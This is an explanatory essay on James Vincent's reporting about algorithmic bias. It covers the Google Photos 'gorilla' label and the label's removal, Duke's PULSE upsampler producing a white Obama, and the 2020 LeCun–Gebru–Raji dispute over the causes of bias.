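# James Vincent's reporting on algorithmic bias, from Google Photos to the PULSE upsampler

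## Google Photos and the blocked "gorilla" label, 2015 to 2026

James Vincent is a journalist in the UK and a former senior editor at The Verge, a US technology news site, where he specialised in artificial intelligence, according to the radio programme Science Friday. Two of his Verge articles, from January 2018 and June 2020, deal with algorithmic bias, which means systematic errors or outputs of a computer system that affect different groups of people unequally. The 2018 article covered what Google did after Google Photos, an app that labels users' pictures automatically, put an insulting label on photos of Black people.

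Such labels come from an image classifier, a program that assigns labels such as "dog" or "bridge" to pictures. Engineers train it on many correctly labelled pictures (the training data) instead of writing its rules by hand. The program gives each picture a score for every label on its list, and when the scores are wrong, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. After millions of pictures, the scores are usually accurate for new photos too. The app then attaches any label whose score exceeds a threshold chosen by the company.

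A classifier can miss a dog in a picture, or it can label a picture "dog" when there is no dog in it, which is a false positive. Raising the threshold for applying a label gives fewer false positives and more misses.

Training data affect both. If a group of people is rare in the data, training offers few chances to correct mistakes on that group, which is one source of dataset bias. Overall accuracy can hide this bias. For example, a hypothetical classifier that errs on 1% of photos of most people, but on 10% of photos of a group that makes up 2% of the test set, has an overall error rate of about 1.2%, which looks fine.

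### The 2015 mistake

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. On June 28, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old freelance web developer in New York, noticed that the app had sorted his pictures by what they showed. It had correctly identified his brother's graduation but had filed a series of concert photos under "gorillas". Alciné told the story that autumn in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015).

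Google Photos applied the label to more than 80 photos, all taken nearly a year earlier in Prospect Park, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021). A classifier that mislabels one photo of a person will probably mislabel the next one taken in the same light. The 2021 article mentions only a friend of Alciné's, who was Black, in the pictures, while WNYC reported that Alciné was in them too. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter with the words "My friend is not a gorilla", and asked Google what sample images could have led to this. Comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult, which Alciné traced back to slavery when he spoke to WNYC.

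Yonatan Zunger, then the chief architect of Google's social products, replied to him on Twitter, "This is 100% not OK." BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes his reply and the company's official apology, in which a spokeswoman said Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Zunger said engineers had already taken steps to prevent a repeat and were working on two longer-term fixes, a list of words to be careful about in photos of people and better recognition of dark-skinned faces. The immediate step was to remove the gorilla label. According to WNYC, the company took 14 hours to respond.

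Only better recognition would have repaired the classifier. A list of risky words leaves it as it was and changes what users see.

Zunger also said that Google used to have trouble with people of all races being tagged as dogs. If so, confusing people with animals was a general weakness of the software, and this case stood out because of what the label meant, which no classifier could have learned from labelled photos. His remark doesn't establish whether the error affected Black people more often. Alciné suspected the training data, and told the BBC that he wanted to know what kinds of images and people Google had started from.

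Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave a partial explanation in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They said that the company had put too few photos of Black people into the training data, and that it had missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch. Zunger, writing two years after the incident, said that the training data had included people of all races, but that photographers' idea of a good picture still favoured white faces. The two accounts could both be true, since a dataset can include people of all races and still have too few photos of Black people, but neither includes figures.

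### Wired's test and Vincent's article

In January 2018 the magazine Wired checked on the longer-term fixes. Its reporters uploaded animal pictures to Google Photos, 40,000 of them by Gizmodo's count. Searches by name correctly returned baboons, gibbons and marmosets, but found no gorillas or chimpanzees. A Google spokesperson confirmed that "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" had remained blocked since Alciné's tweet, and said image labelling was "still early" and "nowhere near perfect".

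The app returned nothing for "monkey" but could find baboons and marmosets, which are monkeys, under their own names. The block therefore applied to particular words and did not stop the app from recognizing most of these animals.

Vincent covered the findings for The Verge in a short news piece, *Google 'fixed' its racist algorithm by removing gorillas from its image-labeling tech* (2018). He ran no test of his own and credited Wired for the findings, including a second one that searches for "black man" or "black woman" returned black-and-white photos, sorted by gender. Vincent added his own judgement that, nearly three years on, Google "hasn't really fixed anything". It had blocked the label, presumably because it preferred to limit the service rather than risk another such mistake.

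Vincent also called the episode a reminder of how hard it is to make AI software consistent and robust, especially when the people who train and test it are not a diverse group. He only supposed that this lack of diversity applied to Google Photos. The former employees later said that too few people had tested the feature, but their account does not mention who the testers were.

Vincent was less consistent about the reason for the block. He first wrote that Google "was not able to come up with a more complete solution", but in the next paragraph he said it was unclear whether Google couldn't fix the problem, didn't want to spend the resources, or was being too cautious. The second statement fits the evidence he had. New York magazine, reporting the same test, also left the question open, though it suggested more harshly that a proper fix might not be worth the money to Google.

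Vincent also reports that the categories blocked in the consumer app were still available on Google Assistant and through Cloud Vision, the image recognition service Google sells to other companies. He doesn't use this fact to narrow down his three explanations, but it makes it harder to believe that Google's software couldn't recognise a gorilla, since a company would be unlikely to sell a label that its software could not apply.

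It does not show that Google had fixed the fault, though. The 2015 error was labeling photos of people as gorillas, and a classifier can give every gorilla a high score and still occasionally score a photo of a person above the threshold. Checking for that error would have required running a very large number of photos of dark-skinned people through the software and counting how often it returned "gorilla". Vincent reports no such count, and an outsider could not have made one in Google Photos because Google had removed the label.

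"Hasn't really fixed anything" is therefore a fair description of the product. Google had promised better recognition, but the only remedy users could see in 2018 was a missing label, which Google confirmed. As a claim about the underlying technology, the phrase goes further than Wired's evidence, because Google may have improved the classifier a great deal by then or hardly at all.

### Why a company might block a word

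The arithmetic of large numbers gives a company a decent reason to do what Google did. Suppose (the error rate is invented) that engineers retrain the classifier until it puts "gorilla" on only one in every 10 million photos of people. That would be an extraordinarily good classifier. A billion photos of people would still produce

1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100

insulting labels. Google Photos works at that scale: in Google's *Ask Photos*, its announcement of a new search feature, the company gave the number of uploads as more than 6 billion a day. If a sixth of those pictures show people, the invented classifier makes its 100 mistakes daily. They would not be spread evenly either. Alciné got more than 80 at once.

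Blocking the label makes it harder for people to find their zoo pictures, but Margaret Mitchell thought the choice was easy. Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident, co-founded its Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team. She told The New York Times in 2023 that she had favoured removing the label, "at least for a while", given how rarely anyone needs to label a gorilla and how much harm the stereotype does. When billions of people use a service, even a rare glitch will affect someone, and in her view a single one can have "massive social ramifications".

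A company also can't easily check that it has reached such a low rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent photos is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a rate of one in 10 million, engineers would need about 30 million photos of people, none of them labelled "gorilla", to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. The photos would also have to resemble what users upload, including badly lit concert photos. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC in 2015 that teaching a machine to catch all the different types of error would take "thousands or millions of examples", and that a company using such a system has to accept that there will be mistakes.

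The app could suppress "gorilla" only when the classifier also gives an appreciable score to "person", rather than blocking the label entirely, which would leave most pictures of gorillas searchable. But the software went wrong in 2015 on photos of people with dark skin, and a safeguard that depends on recognising a person is weakest on those photos. The safeguard would also hide a fair number of photos of real gorillas, since people at zoos photograph each other in front of the enclosure.

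The main objection to blocking the label is that users have no more screenshots to post, so outsiders can't tell whether the error rate has fallen. The cause also stays unexamined, at least in public. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* lists several possible causes: training data with few Black people in it, racist tagging by the workers who labelled the pictures, or models that engineers had not optimised for fairness. It argues that nobody can identify the precise cause without an independent audit. These causes call for different repairs, and any of them could remain while the label is blocked.

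An unrepaired weakness can also turn up in another product. In 2023, The New York Times reported that Google's Nest home-security camera, which sorts people at the door into familiar and unfamiliar, had mistaken some Black people for animals during internal testing years after the Photos incident, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Google rushed out a fix before customers had the feature, the Times reported. Removing a word from Google Photos had not helped the camera, but this time Google found the fault early and on its own.

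All told, the block looks like a sound emergency measure and a poor place to stop. Mitchell's own phrase was "for a while".

### From the 2023 test to the Gemini search

The block on the "gorilla" label was still in place in May 2023, when reporters at The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects in the photo apps of four companies. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos and did well on most other animals. It found nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection had pictures of all of them. The only primate it found was the lemur, a more distant relative of humans.

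Forty-four images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they are enough to detect a block, because a blocked label never appears. The block seemed to have grown, since baboons had come up correctly in Wired's test five years earlier. Michael Marconi, a Google spokesman, confirmed that the company was preventing the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

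Apple Photos behaved almost the same way. It found lemurs but no other primates, and a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the word itself, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals of any kind, so its failure to find gorillas is not evidence of a block. No app in the test found gorillas without also returning other primates. Amazon Photos did return gorillas, but mixed with a range of other primates, and its results for other animals were just as broad.

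The reporters also tried Google Lens, which searches the web from a photo. It suggested a breed when shown a dog, but for a gorilla it gave no name, only "visual matches", which were photos of other gorillas. This is fairly direct evidence that Google was withholding a word its software could have supplied, because the same product matched the gorilla without naming it. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from humans but didn't want to risk their reputations. The companies had published nothing that would let him check. Alciné said that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

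Google has since rebuilt the search around Gemini, its family of large AI models. In September 2024 it began offering Ask Photos, which takes questions in ordinary language, such as what the user ate on a trip to Barcelona, to selected users in the United States. After complaints that Ask Photos was slow on simple searches, Google built the older search into it. According to Google's help page, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, a page of results now appears first, which is usually enough for a word like "dog". For harder questions, the Gemini models continue narrowing the selection in the background. The page still describes the feature as experimental. Users can turn it off and keep the classic search. Mangalam (2026) reports in *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* that since July 2026 those who have opted in can switch between the two on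 the results page.

It is unclear whether either kind of search can now find a gorilla, because no published repeat of the 2023 test has come to light. The closest evidence is a complaint reported by Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, that Ask Photos often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block, but it could equally be poor search, since the users Shah cites also failed to find pictures by the text in them.

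Google Photos still seems to block searches for particular words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a user's report from August that "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing from the user's own library, in either Ask Photos or classic search. "Hemp" brought up the expected photos. The report comes from one person, and Android Authority was still waiting for Google's explanation, but Wired found the same pattern in 2018, when "monkey" failed and "marmoset" worked. Searching a handful of zoo photos for "gorilla", once with Ask Photos on and once with it off, would show whether that word is still blocked.

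## PULSE and the white Obama, June 2020

Vincent's other article on bias is about PULSE, a program from Duke University that generates faces instead of labelling them. It uses upsampling, which means producing a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one. In June 2020 someone put a pixelated photo of Barack Obama through PULSE and got back a sharp portrait of a white man. People argued about the result for days, partly because it wasn't obvious which part of the system had gone wrong.

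### Why a pixelated photo has many possible originals

Shrinking an image throws information away. In the simplest method, a program replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with one pixel of the block's average brightness. Blocks with the values (100, 100, 100, 100) and (40, 160, 60, 140) both become 100, because each adds up to 400. Even with better software, someone who has only the 100 can't tell whether the original was a flat grey patch or a strong pattern.

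PULSE can enlarge a 16×16-pixel image to 1024×1024, turning each input pixel into 64 × 64 = 4,096 output pixels. Nearly all the large images that shrink to a given input are noise, but a great many are plausible faces, possibly of different people. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows several faces that look nothing alike but shrink to the same small picture.

The pixels don't establish a person's race either, though they are evidence about it. A pixel's brightness depends on the lighting as well as the skin, so a light-skinned face in dim light can shrink to much the same values as a dark-skinned face in bright light.

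Earlier upsampling programs learned from pairs of small and large photos, and their training penalised the squared difference between the program's output and the true photo. The output with the lowest expected penalty is the average of all the plausible answers. If the two blocks above are equally likely, the best output is (70, 130, 80, 120), which matches neither of them. Averaging plausible faces in this way produces a blurry face.

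### How PULSE finds a face

Menon and colleagues' method searches for any realistic face that matches the input when shrunk, rather than trying to recover the original. It gets its faces from StyleGAN, an artificial face generator that Nvidia researchers described in 2018.

StyleGAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One, the generator, produces faces, and the other learns to tell them from real photos, until the fakes are hard to detect. The real photos were 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Karras, Laine and Aila acknowledged in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) that the collection inherits "all the biases of that website". After training, the generator turns a list of 512 numbers into a face. The set of all such lists is called the latent space.

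PULSE searches that space as follows:

1. It picks a random list of numbers, *z*.
2. The generator, *G*, turns the list into a large face, *G*(*z*).
3. A shrinking function, *DS* (for "downscale"), reduces the face to the size of the input image, *I*.
4. PULSE subtracts the two small images pixel by pixel and combines the differences into one number, ‖*DS*(*G*(*z*)) − *I*‖. The number is zero only if the images are identical.
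5. It calculates which small change to *z* would reduce this mismatch fastest, makes the change, and goes back to step 2.

After 100 rounds, which take about five seconds on one graphics processor, the face is acceptable if

‖*DS*(*G*(*z*)) − *I*‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance, 0.001 in the original experiments. Nothing in this condition refers to the person in the photo. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, gave PULSE a shrunken picture of a plush giraffe and got a human face with orange skin and glowing blue eyes, which she shows in *Depixellation or hallucination* (2020).

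The search also has to stay among lists that StyleGAN can turn into a proper face. In training, each of the 512 numbers in a list came at random from a bell curve centred on zero. With so many numbers, the variation mostly cancels out, and their squares nearly always add up to about 512. The length of a list is the square root of that sum, so almost every list has a length near √512, or 22.6, and lies close to the surface of a sphere with that radius. The generator had practically no training on lists near the centre.

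Some earlier searches penalised improbable lists. This penalty pulls the search towards the centre, because zero is the most likely value for each number on its own. PULSE instead keeps *z* on the sphere by putting the list back on the surface after every change.

A single list of 512 numbers was too inflexible to match most inputs. The part of StyleGAN that draws the picture has 18 layers, which normally all receive the same list. PULSE lets the 18 copies differ, with a penalty that grows with the angles between them. When the researchers loosened the limits further, they generally got unrealistic faces or images that weren't faces.

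### A test that could not show the fault

In the original evaluation, 40 people rated how good the images looked, from 1 to 5. PULSE averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real photos and 2.92 for the best rival. The images were only 128×128 pixels because the rival methods went no higher. For full-size faces, the researchers used an automatic measure of naturalness, and PULSE scored better than the real photos.

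A method can outscore real photos only if the scoring ignores resemblance to them. On pixel-by-pixel closeness to the original, PULSE did worse than bicubic scaling, an ordinary way of enlarging a picture by smoothing between its pixels (22.01 against 23.40, where higher is closer). Menon and colleagues report these figures in an appendix and say the figures have no meaningful implications for their work, which did not aim for closeness to the original.

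The test photos came from CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. In The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases, this time* (2020), Sachit Menon, a recent Duke graduate and one of two joint first authors, said 90% of the people in the CelebA photos were white. Kärkkäinen and Joo had already found in *FairFace* (2019) that most face datasets, especially those built from celebrities or politicians, consist largely of white faces.

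With that mix, the average can hide poor results for people who aren't white, just as a classifier's overall accuracy can. Taking a full point off every photo of them would have lowered the average by only 0.1. But there is no reason to expect lower scores, because a convincing white face made from a photo of a Black actor deserves a good mark for realism. Alex Damian, the other joint first author, told The Register that a test set with more people of colour would have revealed the problem. It probably would have, but only because someone would have looked at the pictures, since the scores could have stayed just as high.

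The original conference version of *PULSE* (2020) said that StyleGAN might not cover the full range of faces, but reported no sign of this in practice. The revised version added that bias may explain why no sign appeared.

Menon, who is Indian, also told The Register about trying PULSE on himself: "Sometimes it worked, but a lot of the times it would make me white." He said the group realised the tool was biased when they found a study in which only about 3% of StyleGAN's faces were Indian. The article doesn't give the date of his test, so it is unclear whether he ran it before the public noticed the problem.

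### The Obama image

Running the Duke code took some technical skill until the programmer Denis Malimonov built Face Depixelizer, a notebook that runs PULSE in a web browser. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project to 19 June 2020. The next day the Twitter user Chicken3gg posted the Obama result. PetaPixel's *This AI Turns Pixel Faces Into 'Photos'* (2020) includes it among several tweets. Responding to the wider worry that the tool could unmask people, Malimonov said it "will not restore the original face".

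Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning engineer, then ran the code himself to check that the image was genuine. It also produced white-looking faces from photos of him, the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the actress Lucy Liu. He told Vice, in *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem In a Nutshell*, that he wasn't surprised, and that this case stood out because people could recognise Obama even in the blurred version. Most viewers would have had nothing to compare the result with if the photo had shown a stranger.

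These examples don't give an error rate, since people share the striking results. Menon and colleagues later explained that the first public release of the code also had a fault that made it return a face even when the search had failed to find a good enough match. Some of the faces posted that weekend may therefore not have met PULSE's own condition, and no one seems to have checked whether the white Obama did.

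People used the notebook to try PULSE on a wide range of people, which hadn't been done in the published evaluation. Kurenkov (2020) argues in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* that this is a reason for researchers to publish interactive demonstrations as well as code.

### Vincent's article

Vincent's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) appeared in The Verge on 23 June. He accurately explains that PULSE generates a new face that looks the same as the input once pixelated, rather than enhancing the original picture, and he compares this to making different dishes from one set of ingredients.

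To explain the bias, Vincent quotes a statement that PULSE's creators posted on GitHub. They agreed that it produced white faces "much more frequently than faces of people of color" and said that it had "likely" picked up this bias from StyleGAN's training photos, but they did not rule out other causes. Vincent drops the "likely" in his paraphrase, writing that the program "defaults to white features" because of the training data. He soon corrects that impression by reporting that some experts doubted this was dataset bias at all.

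His example is Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, who suggested that the fault lay in PULSE's search. Klingemann got more varied faces, including more that weren't white, by using the same StyleGAN model and the same pixelated Obama but starting from different random places in latent space. He told Vincent that "probably millions of possible faces" reduce to the same pixels and are all equally "correct".

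Klingemann's faces are good evidence that StyleGAN could produce a non-white match for this input, so the training data hadn't made one impossible. They don't show that such matches were common. He also warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples, which applies to his own pictures too. Fabian Offert, in *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, called the improvement marginal.

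Two faces are "equally correct" only by PULSE's condition, which is that each must shrink to match the input. Both can match it perfectly even when one is far more likely to be its source.

Vincent also warns that police might adopt tools like PULSE. He writes that they are unlikely to be useful for surveillance because the faces they produce are imaginary, but that huge technical flaws haven't stopped police from adopting technology before. Offert and Shane had the same worry. PULSE's authors called identifying people with it "impossible" in a note on the project's code page. They are right that PULSE can't recover a face, but their claim in later documentation that it demonstrates that face recognition isn't possible from low-resolution images is too strong. Thousands of people recognised Obama from the pixelated photo. Picking a known face from memory or a database takes much less information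 than drawing an unknown one.

Much of the rest of the article covers the row over a tweet by Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had blamed the result on biased data. Vincent concludes that the image is valuable because it conveys "at an intuitive level" how pervasive AI bias is. But he thinks it hides the fact that the problem "goes far deeper than any dataset or algorithm" and needs more than technical fixes.

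The PULSE case supports a narrower version of Vincent's claim about AI. Neither the training data nor the search explains why a method for upsampling faces reached a major conference without a test on a broad range of faces. The authors told The Register that they had used CelebA, which was nine-tenths white, because it was a common benchmark in their field. That is a fault in how researchers test their work, and a better StyleGAN would not have corrected it. Vincent didn't have the detail about CelebA and knew only that the researchers hadn't noticed the bias before the tool spread. His wider claim needs more cases than this one to support it.

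### What the authors checked afterwards

Menon and colleagues soon added a section on bias to their paper, along with a model card, a short document that sets out a model's purpose, tests and limits. In the card, they describe the face version as "purely" an art project and say that testing on CelebA HQ led to a biased evaluation.

The new section discusses several possible causes. One is that StyleGAN kept people of colour in a sparse region of latent space, away from the sphere PULSE searches. Trying spheres of different radius "did not seem to have an effect". Another is that such faces were on the sphere but the search failed to reach them. Enough random starts should then have found some, but these made no apparent difference either.

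The second result conflicts with Klingemann's, since he credited his more varied faces to different random starts. He may have searched a wider space, which could explain the difference. The authors note that others had found more diverse images by letting StyleGAN's 18 lists vary freely, but that this space also contains pictures of cats, so a match there might not be a face StyleGAN would normally produce. It is unclear whether Klingemann searched this space.

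Alternatively, they may have been counting different things. Suppose one start in ten leads to a Black face (an invented rate). Someone who tries 20 starts has an 88% chance of seeing at least one and can fairly report more variety, even though nine results in ten are still not Black. The authors give no counts for their check, and Klingemann published only a few images, so the conflict remains unresolved.

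They also tested whether PULSE failed more often on some groups, using 100 photos per group from FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo's racially balanced collection, and running PULSE five times on each photo. PULSE found an acceptable image for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, with the other four groups at 87.0% or 87.4%. White faces had the second-lowest rate, but they should have had the highest if failed searches caused the bias. With so few photos, the four-point gap between Black and white faces could easily be chance.

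These percentages measure only how often PULSE found a face that shrank to the input, so a Black woman who came out as a white man counts as a success. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, mistakenly reported them as PULSE's "accuracy with respect to race" after PULSE's authors "trained their system on a more diverse dataset". They had done no such training and used FairFace only as a test set. Other researchers later retrained upsampling methods on balanced data, and the results matched the originals better for all races (*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, 2024).

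PULSE also fails for reasons unrelated to race. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) describes a run of the released code on 30,000 celebrity photos, with twice the usual number of steps. The code returned nothing for 7,908 of them. Typical obstacles were hats, sunglasses and hands in front of the face. One analyst who browsed the images had the impression that most of the high-quality results were lighter-skinned faces.

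So the PULSE researchers mainly suspected StyleGAN. They cited *Analyzing demographic bias in artificially generated facial pictures* (Salminen, Jung and colleagues, 2020), which found that of 10,000 faces made by a generator of this kind, 72.6% were white and 10.1% Black. Some researchers suspected mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator leaves out some kinds of image that were in its training data. But the training photos were already skewed. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had people label 1,000 of them, and 69% were labeled white and 4% Black. They also trained a later version of StyleGAN, which reproduced the racial mix of whatever photos it was trained on.

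How people use a generator can still make the skew worse. Truncation is a common trick that improves picture quality by pulling the lists towards the average. When Maluleke and colleagues applied it, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to zero at the stronger of two settings.

A skewed generator doesn't by itself turn Obama white, because the pixels count too. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a Black face is 20 times as likely as a white one to shrink to a particular set of dark pixels. Consider a method that chose among the matching faces in proportion to how often StyleGAN produces them. Counting only these two groups, the chance that it returned a Black face would be

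(20 × 10.1) ÷ (20 × 10.1 + 72.6) ≈ 74%

even though StyleGAN makes seven white faces for every Black one. PULSE doesn't choose in proportion. It returns whichever face the search reaches from a random start, and the authors' checks did not compare it with a method that draws matching faces by their probability, as researchers did the following year.

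## LeCun, Gebru and Raji on who is responsible for bias, June 2020

Yann LeCun, whose tweet started the row, had founded Facebook's AI research lab in 2013 and won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. His most prominent critic was Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team and a co-founder of the group Black in AI. She and Joy Buolamwini had shown in 2018 that commercial face-analysis software was much less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji, who researches AI accountability, answered LeCun in Vincent's article.

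LeCun, Gebru and Raji were arguing about what had gone wrong in PULSE, what causes bias in machine learning generally, and who has to deal with it. The tweets mixed these questions together, but a reader can agree with LeCun on one and with his critics on another.

### The exchange, 21 to 28 June

Andrey Kurenkov collected most of the tweets for The Gradient. On 21 June, LeCun responded to a post that presented the white Obama as a sign of the dangers of bias in AI. "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote. He said PULSE made everyone look white because its network had trained mainly on pictures of white people. If the "exact" same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, he added, everyone would look African.

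Gebru replied that day that she was sick of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She referred him to a tutorial she had just given with a colleague at CVPR, the conference where the Duke team presented PULSE. During worldwide protests against racism, she asked him to listen, for once, to people from marginalised communities.

LeCun also wrote on 21 June that the people who needed to take more care were "not so much ML researchers but ML engineers", because bias does more harm in a product than in a paper. In a thread of 17 tweets the next day, he said he would have written "only when data is biased" if he had thought data was the sole cause. He listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function (the quantity that training minimises or maximises) and how people deploy the system. But he maintained that in PULSE's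 case the bias "clearly comes from the data".

LeCun ended by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion in which nobody assumed bad intent. Gebru withdrew, writing that she had better things to do.

Much of the anger that week was about this ending. Shannon Vallor, one of the critics, objected that LeCun had lectured an expert without asking her a single question and then told a Black woman to control her emotions. LeCun answered that he had written the thread for everyone following the exchange, and his defenders thought he was arguing patiently while a crowd attacked him. He may well have meant no disrespect, but he was explaining Gebru's own subject to her and did not take up her tutorial. In a harsher opinion column for VentureBeat, Khari Johnson called the episode a missed opportunity for a leader to show leadership.

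Johnson also reported that Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, apologised on 25 June for how the conversation had escalated. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* reports that LeCun told Gebru he admired her work and was sorry that "the way I communicated here became the story". She replied that he was not owning up to the problem, which was "a pattern of marginalization". He left Twitter on 28 June, asking people to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics.

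### What went wrong in PULSE

The Senegal example is LeCun's best argument about PULSE because it changes only the training photos. If the faces PULSE produces then change too, the photos matter. He was also right that the original photos mostly showed white people, who made up more than two-thirds of the sample that Maluleke and colleagues later had people label.

But someone can also keep the photos and change the search, as Klingemann did, and if the faces change, the search matters too. A fault may occur only when a dataset is skewed and the method handles the skew badly, so repairing either would help. Kareem Carr made this point on Twitter, complaining that people were arguing over which of two workable solutions was the real one.

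LeCun's prediction also points to a problem with the method, which he seems not to have intended. If *everyone* came out African, even people with pale skin, the method would be making too little use of the pixels. He may have been exaggerating for a tweet, but "clearly" was too strong for a cause that PULSE's own authors called likely.

In her tweets, Gebru was objecting to a general way of talking about harm, not offering another explanation for PULSE's output. So her objection could be valid even if LeCun was entirely right about why PULSE turned a pixelated photo of Obama into a white man's face.

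### Where bias comes from in general

LeCun argued from history that data was the main source of bias. Until about 2013, he wrote, most systems used features designed by hand. Engineers decided which measurements of a picture the program would use, and those decisions were a primary cause of bias. Modern networks learn their features from raw pixels, and he argued that choosing one standard type of network over another would not by itself favour "people of certain types".

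This argument is reasonable when applied to architecture, but weaker when applied to everything else an engineer chooses. Maxim Raginsky called it "a bold assertion that needs proof". He pointed out that machine-learning researchers normally attribute a system's behaviour to its data, architecture, training procedure and loss function together, and asked why bias should be the exception. Charles Isbell added that letting a network learn its own features is itself a design choice, one that makes the system depend on somebody finding perfect data.

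El Mahdi El Mhamdi gave the most specific counterexample. He wrote that a system trained on the whole American population will make almost everyone look white if training minimises the average error, but might make more people look Black if it minimises the median error. He called these L2 and L1 loss, the usual names for penalising the square of each error and its absolute size, respectively.

A small calculation shows how the penalty matters. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a pixelated patch of skin could have come from originals with a brightness of 200 or of 80, and that 70% of them have 200. The squared penalty is lowest at the average:

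0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 80 = 164

The plain penalty is lowest at the median, which is 200. The data are identical, and the answers differ by 36 points of brightness.

El Mhamdi was therefore right that the loss function matters, but in this example the effect is the opposite of what he predicted, because the darker minority has no effect on the median. The median favours the darker originals only when they are the majority. If 60% of the plausible originals had a brightness of 80, the median would be 80 and the average 128. His example doesn't describe PULSE anyway, since StyleGAN's training minimises neither of these errors.

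LeCun's preferred remedy was to equalise how often each category of people appears during training. Someone replied that this is "also an algorithmic choice". An engineer can do it by collecting more photos of a rare group or by giving the existing ones more weight in training, so whether it fixes the data or the algorithm depends partly on how those terms are defined.

Some biases can't be fixed by correcting the data. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, discusses the LeCun–Gebru dispute and gives the example of Toronto-area school boards that assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were late in hiring teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet waited an extra two weeks. Most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names was already accurate.

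People can also add bias after a program has run. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is* (2021) describes judges in Kentucky who used software that recommended whether to grant bail. They overrode recommendations to grant bail more often when the defendant was Black, which a perfect dataset would not have changed.

These cases refute the claim that bias comes only from data, a claim LeCun had disowned by 22 June, but not his claim that data are the *primary* source of bias in modern systems. Testing that would require estimates of how much each source contributes, and nobody in the exchange gave any. By then both sides accepted much the same list of causes but still disagreed about which of them deserved attention.

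### Researchers or engineers?

Stinson distinguishes where a bias is located in a system from who is to blame for it. A skewed dataset isn't enough to establish whether its collectors were careless, and a model built with good intentions can still be unfair. LeCun's remark about engineers was about blame, so it has to be defended separately from any claim about where the bias is located.

There is a decent argument for holding product engineers more responsible than researchers. Products, unlike most papers, make decisions about people, and the engineers who build them know who will use them and for what. A researcher publishing a general method can't know that. Others added that researchers need the standard datasets, flawed or not, to compare new methods with earlier ones, and that collecting better data is expensive. On this view, it is enough to state clearly that the data are a convenience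 sample and that anyone using the model does so at their own risk.

The critics answered that engineers get their methods from researchers. Michael Rovatsos compared the situation to the discovery that CFCs damage the ozone layer, a problem nobody left to refrigerator manufacturers to solve. LeCun made a version of this argument in his own thread when he warned that anyone who builds on another group's trained model takes on its biases. PULSE relied on Nvidia's ready-made StyleGAN and reached the public through Malimonov's notebook, without any company releasing a product.

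David Ha, a research scientist at Google, had a subtler objection, which was that biased benchmarks shape the methods themselves. Take a test set that is 90% white and two invented methods. Method A scores 95 on white faces and 70 on all others, while method B scores 92 and 90. Their averages are

A: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5
B: 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 90 = 91.8

so researchers would go on to develop A. An engineer who later retrains A on balanced photos may improve it, but B is no longer on offer.

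Labels help against this only if researchers have measured something to put on them. A commenter on Reddit listed steps that need no new data, such as giving more weight to photos of under-represented groups and reporting how far the results differ between groups. PULSE's model card was such a label, but it came only after the Obama image had spread. Gebru had helped to introduce the format in 2019.

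LeCun was right that bias usually does more harm in a product than in a research paper, and engineers should test their systems on the people who will use them. But researchers should also test face methods on a broad range of faces before publication, because this takes little work and saves every later user from discovering any faults alone.

### What Vincent reported

Vincent's article in The Verge covers only part of this dispute. He names Raji and Vidushi Marda as critics, but the archived text, which includes a 24 June update, does not mention Gebru. He quotes LeCun's opening sentence about biased data but omits the next two, on PULSE's training photos and Senegal. His readers therefore saw a sweeping claim about machine learning without LeCun's accompanying explanation of PULSE. Vincent does note, in brackets, that LeCun later acknowledged several causes.

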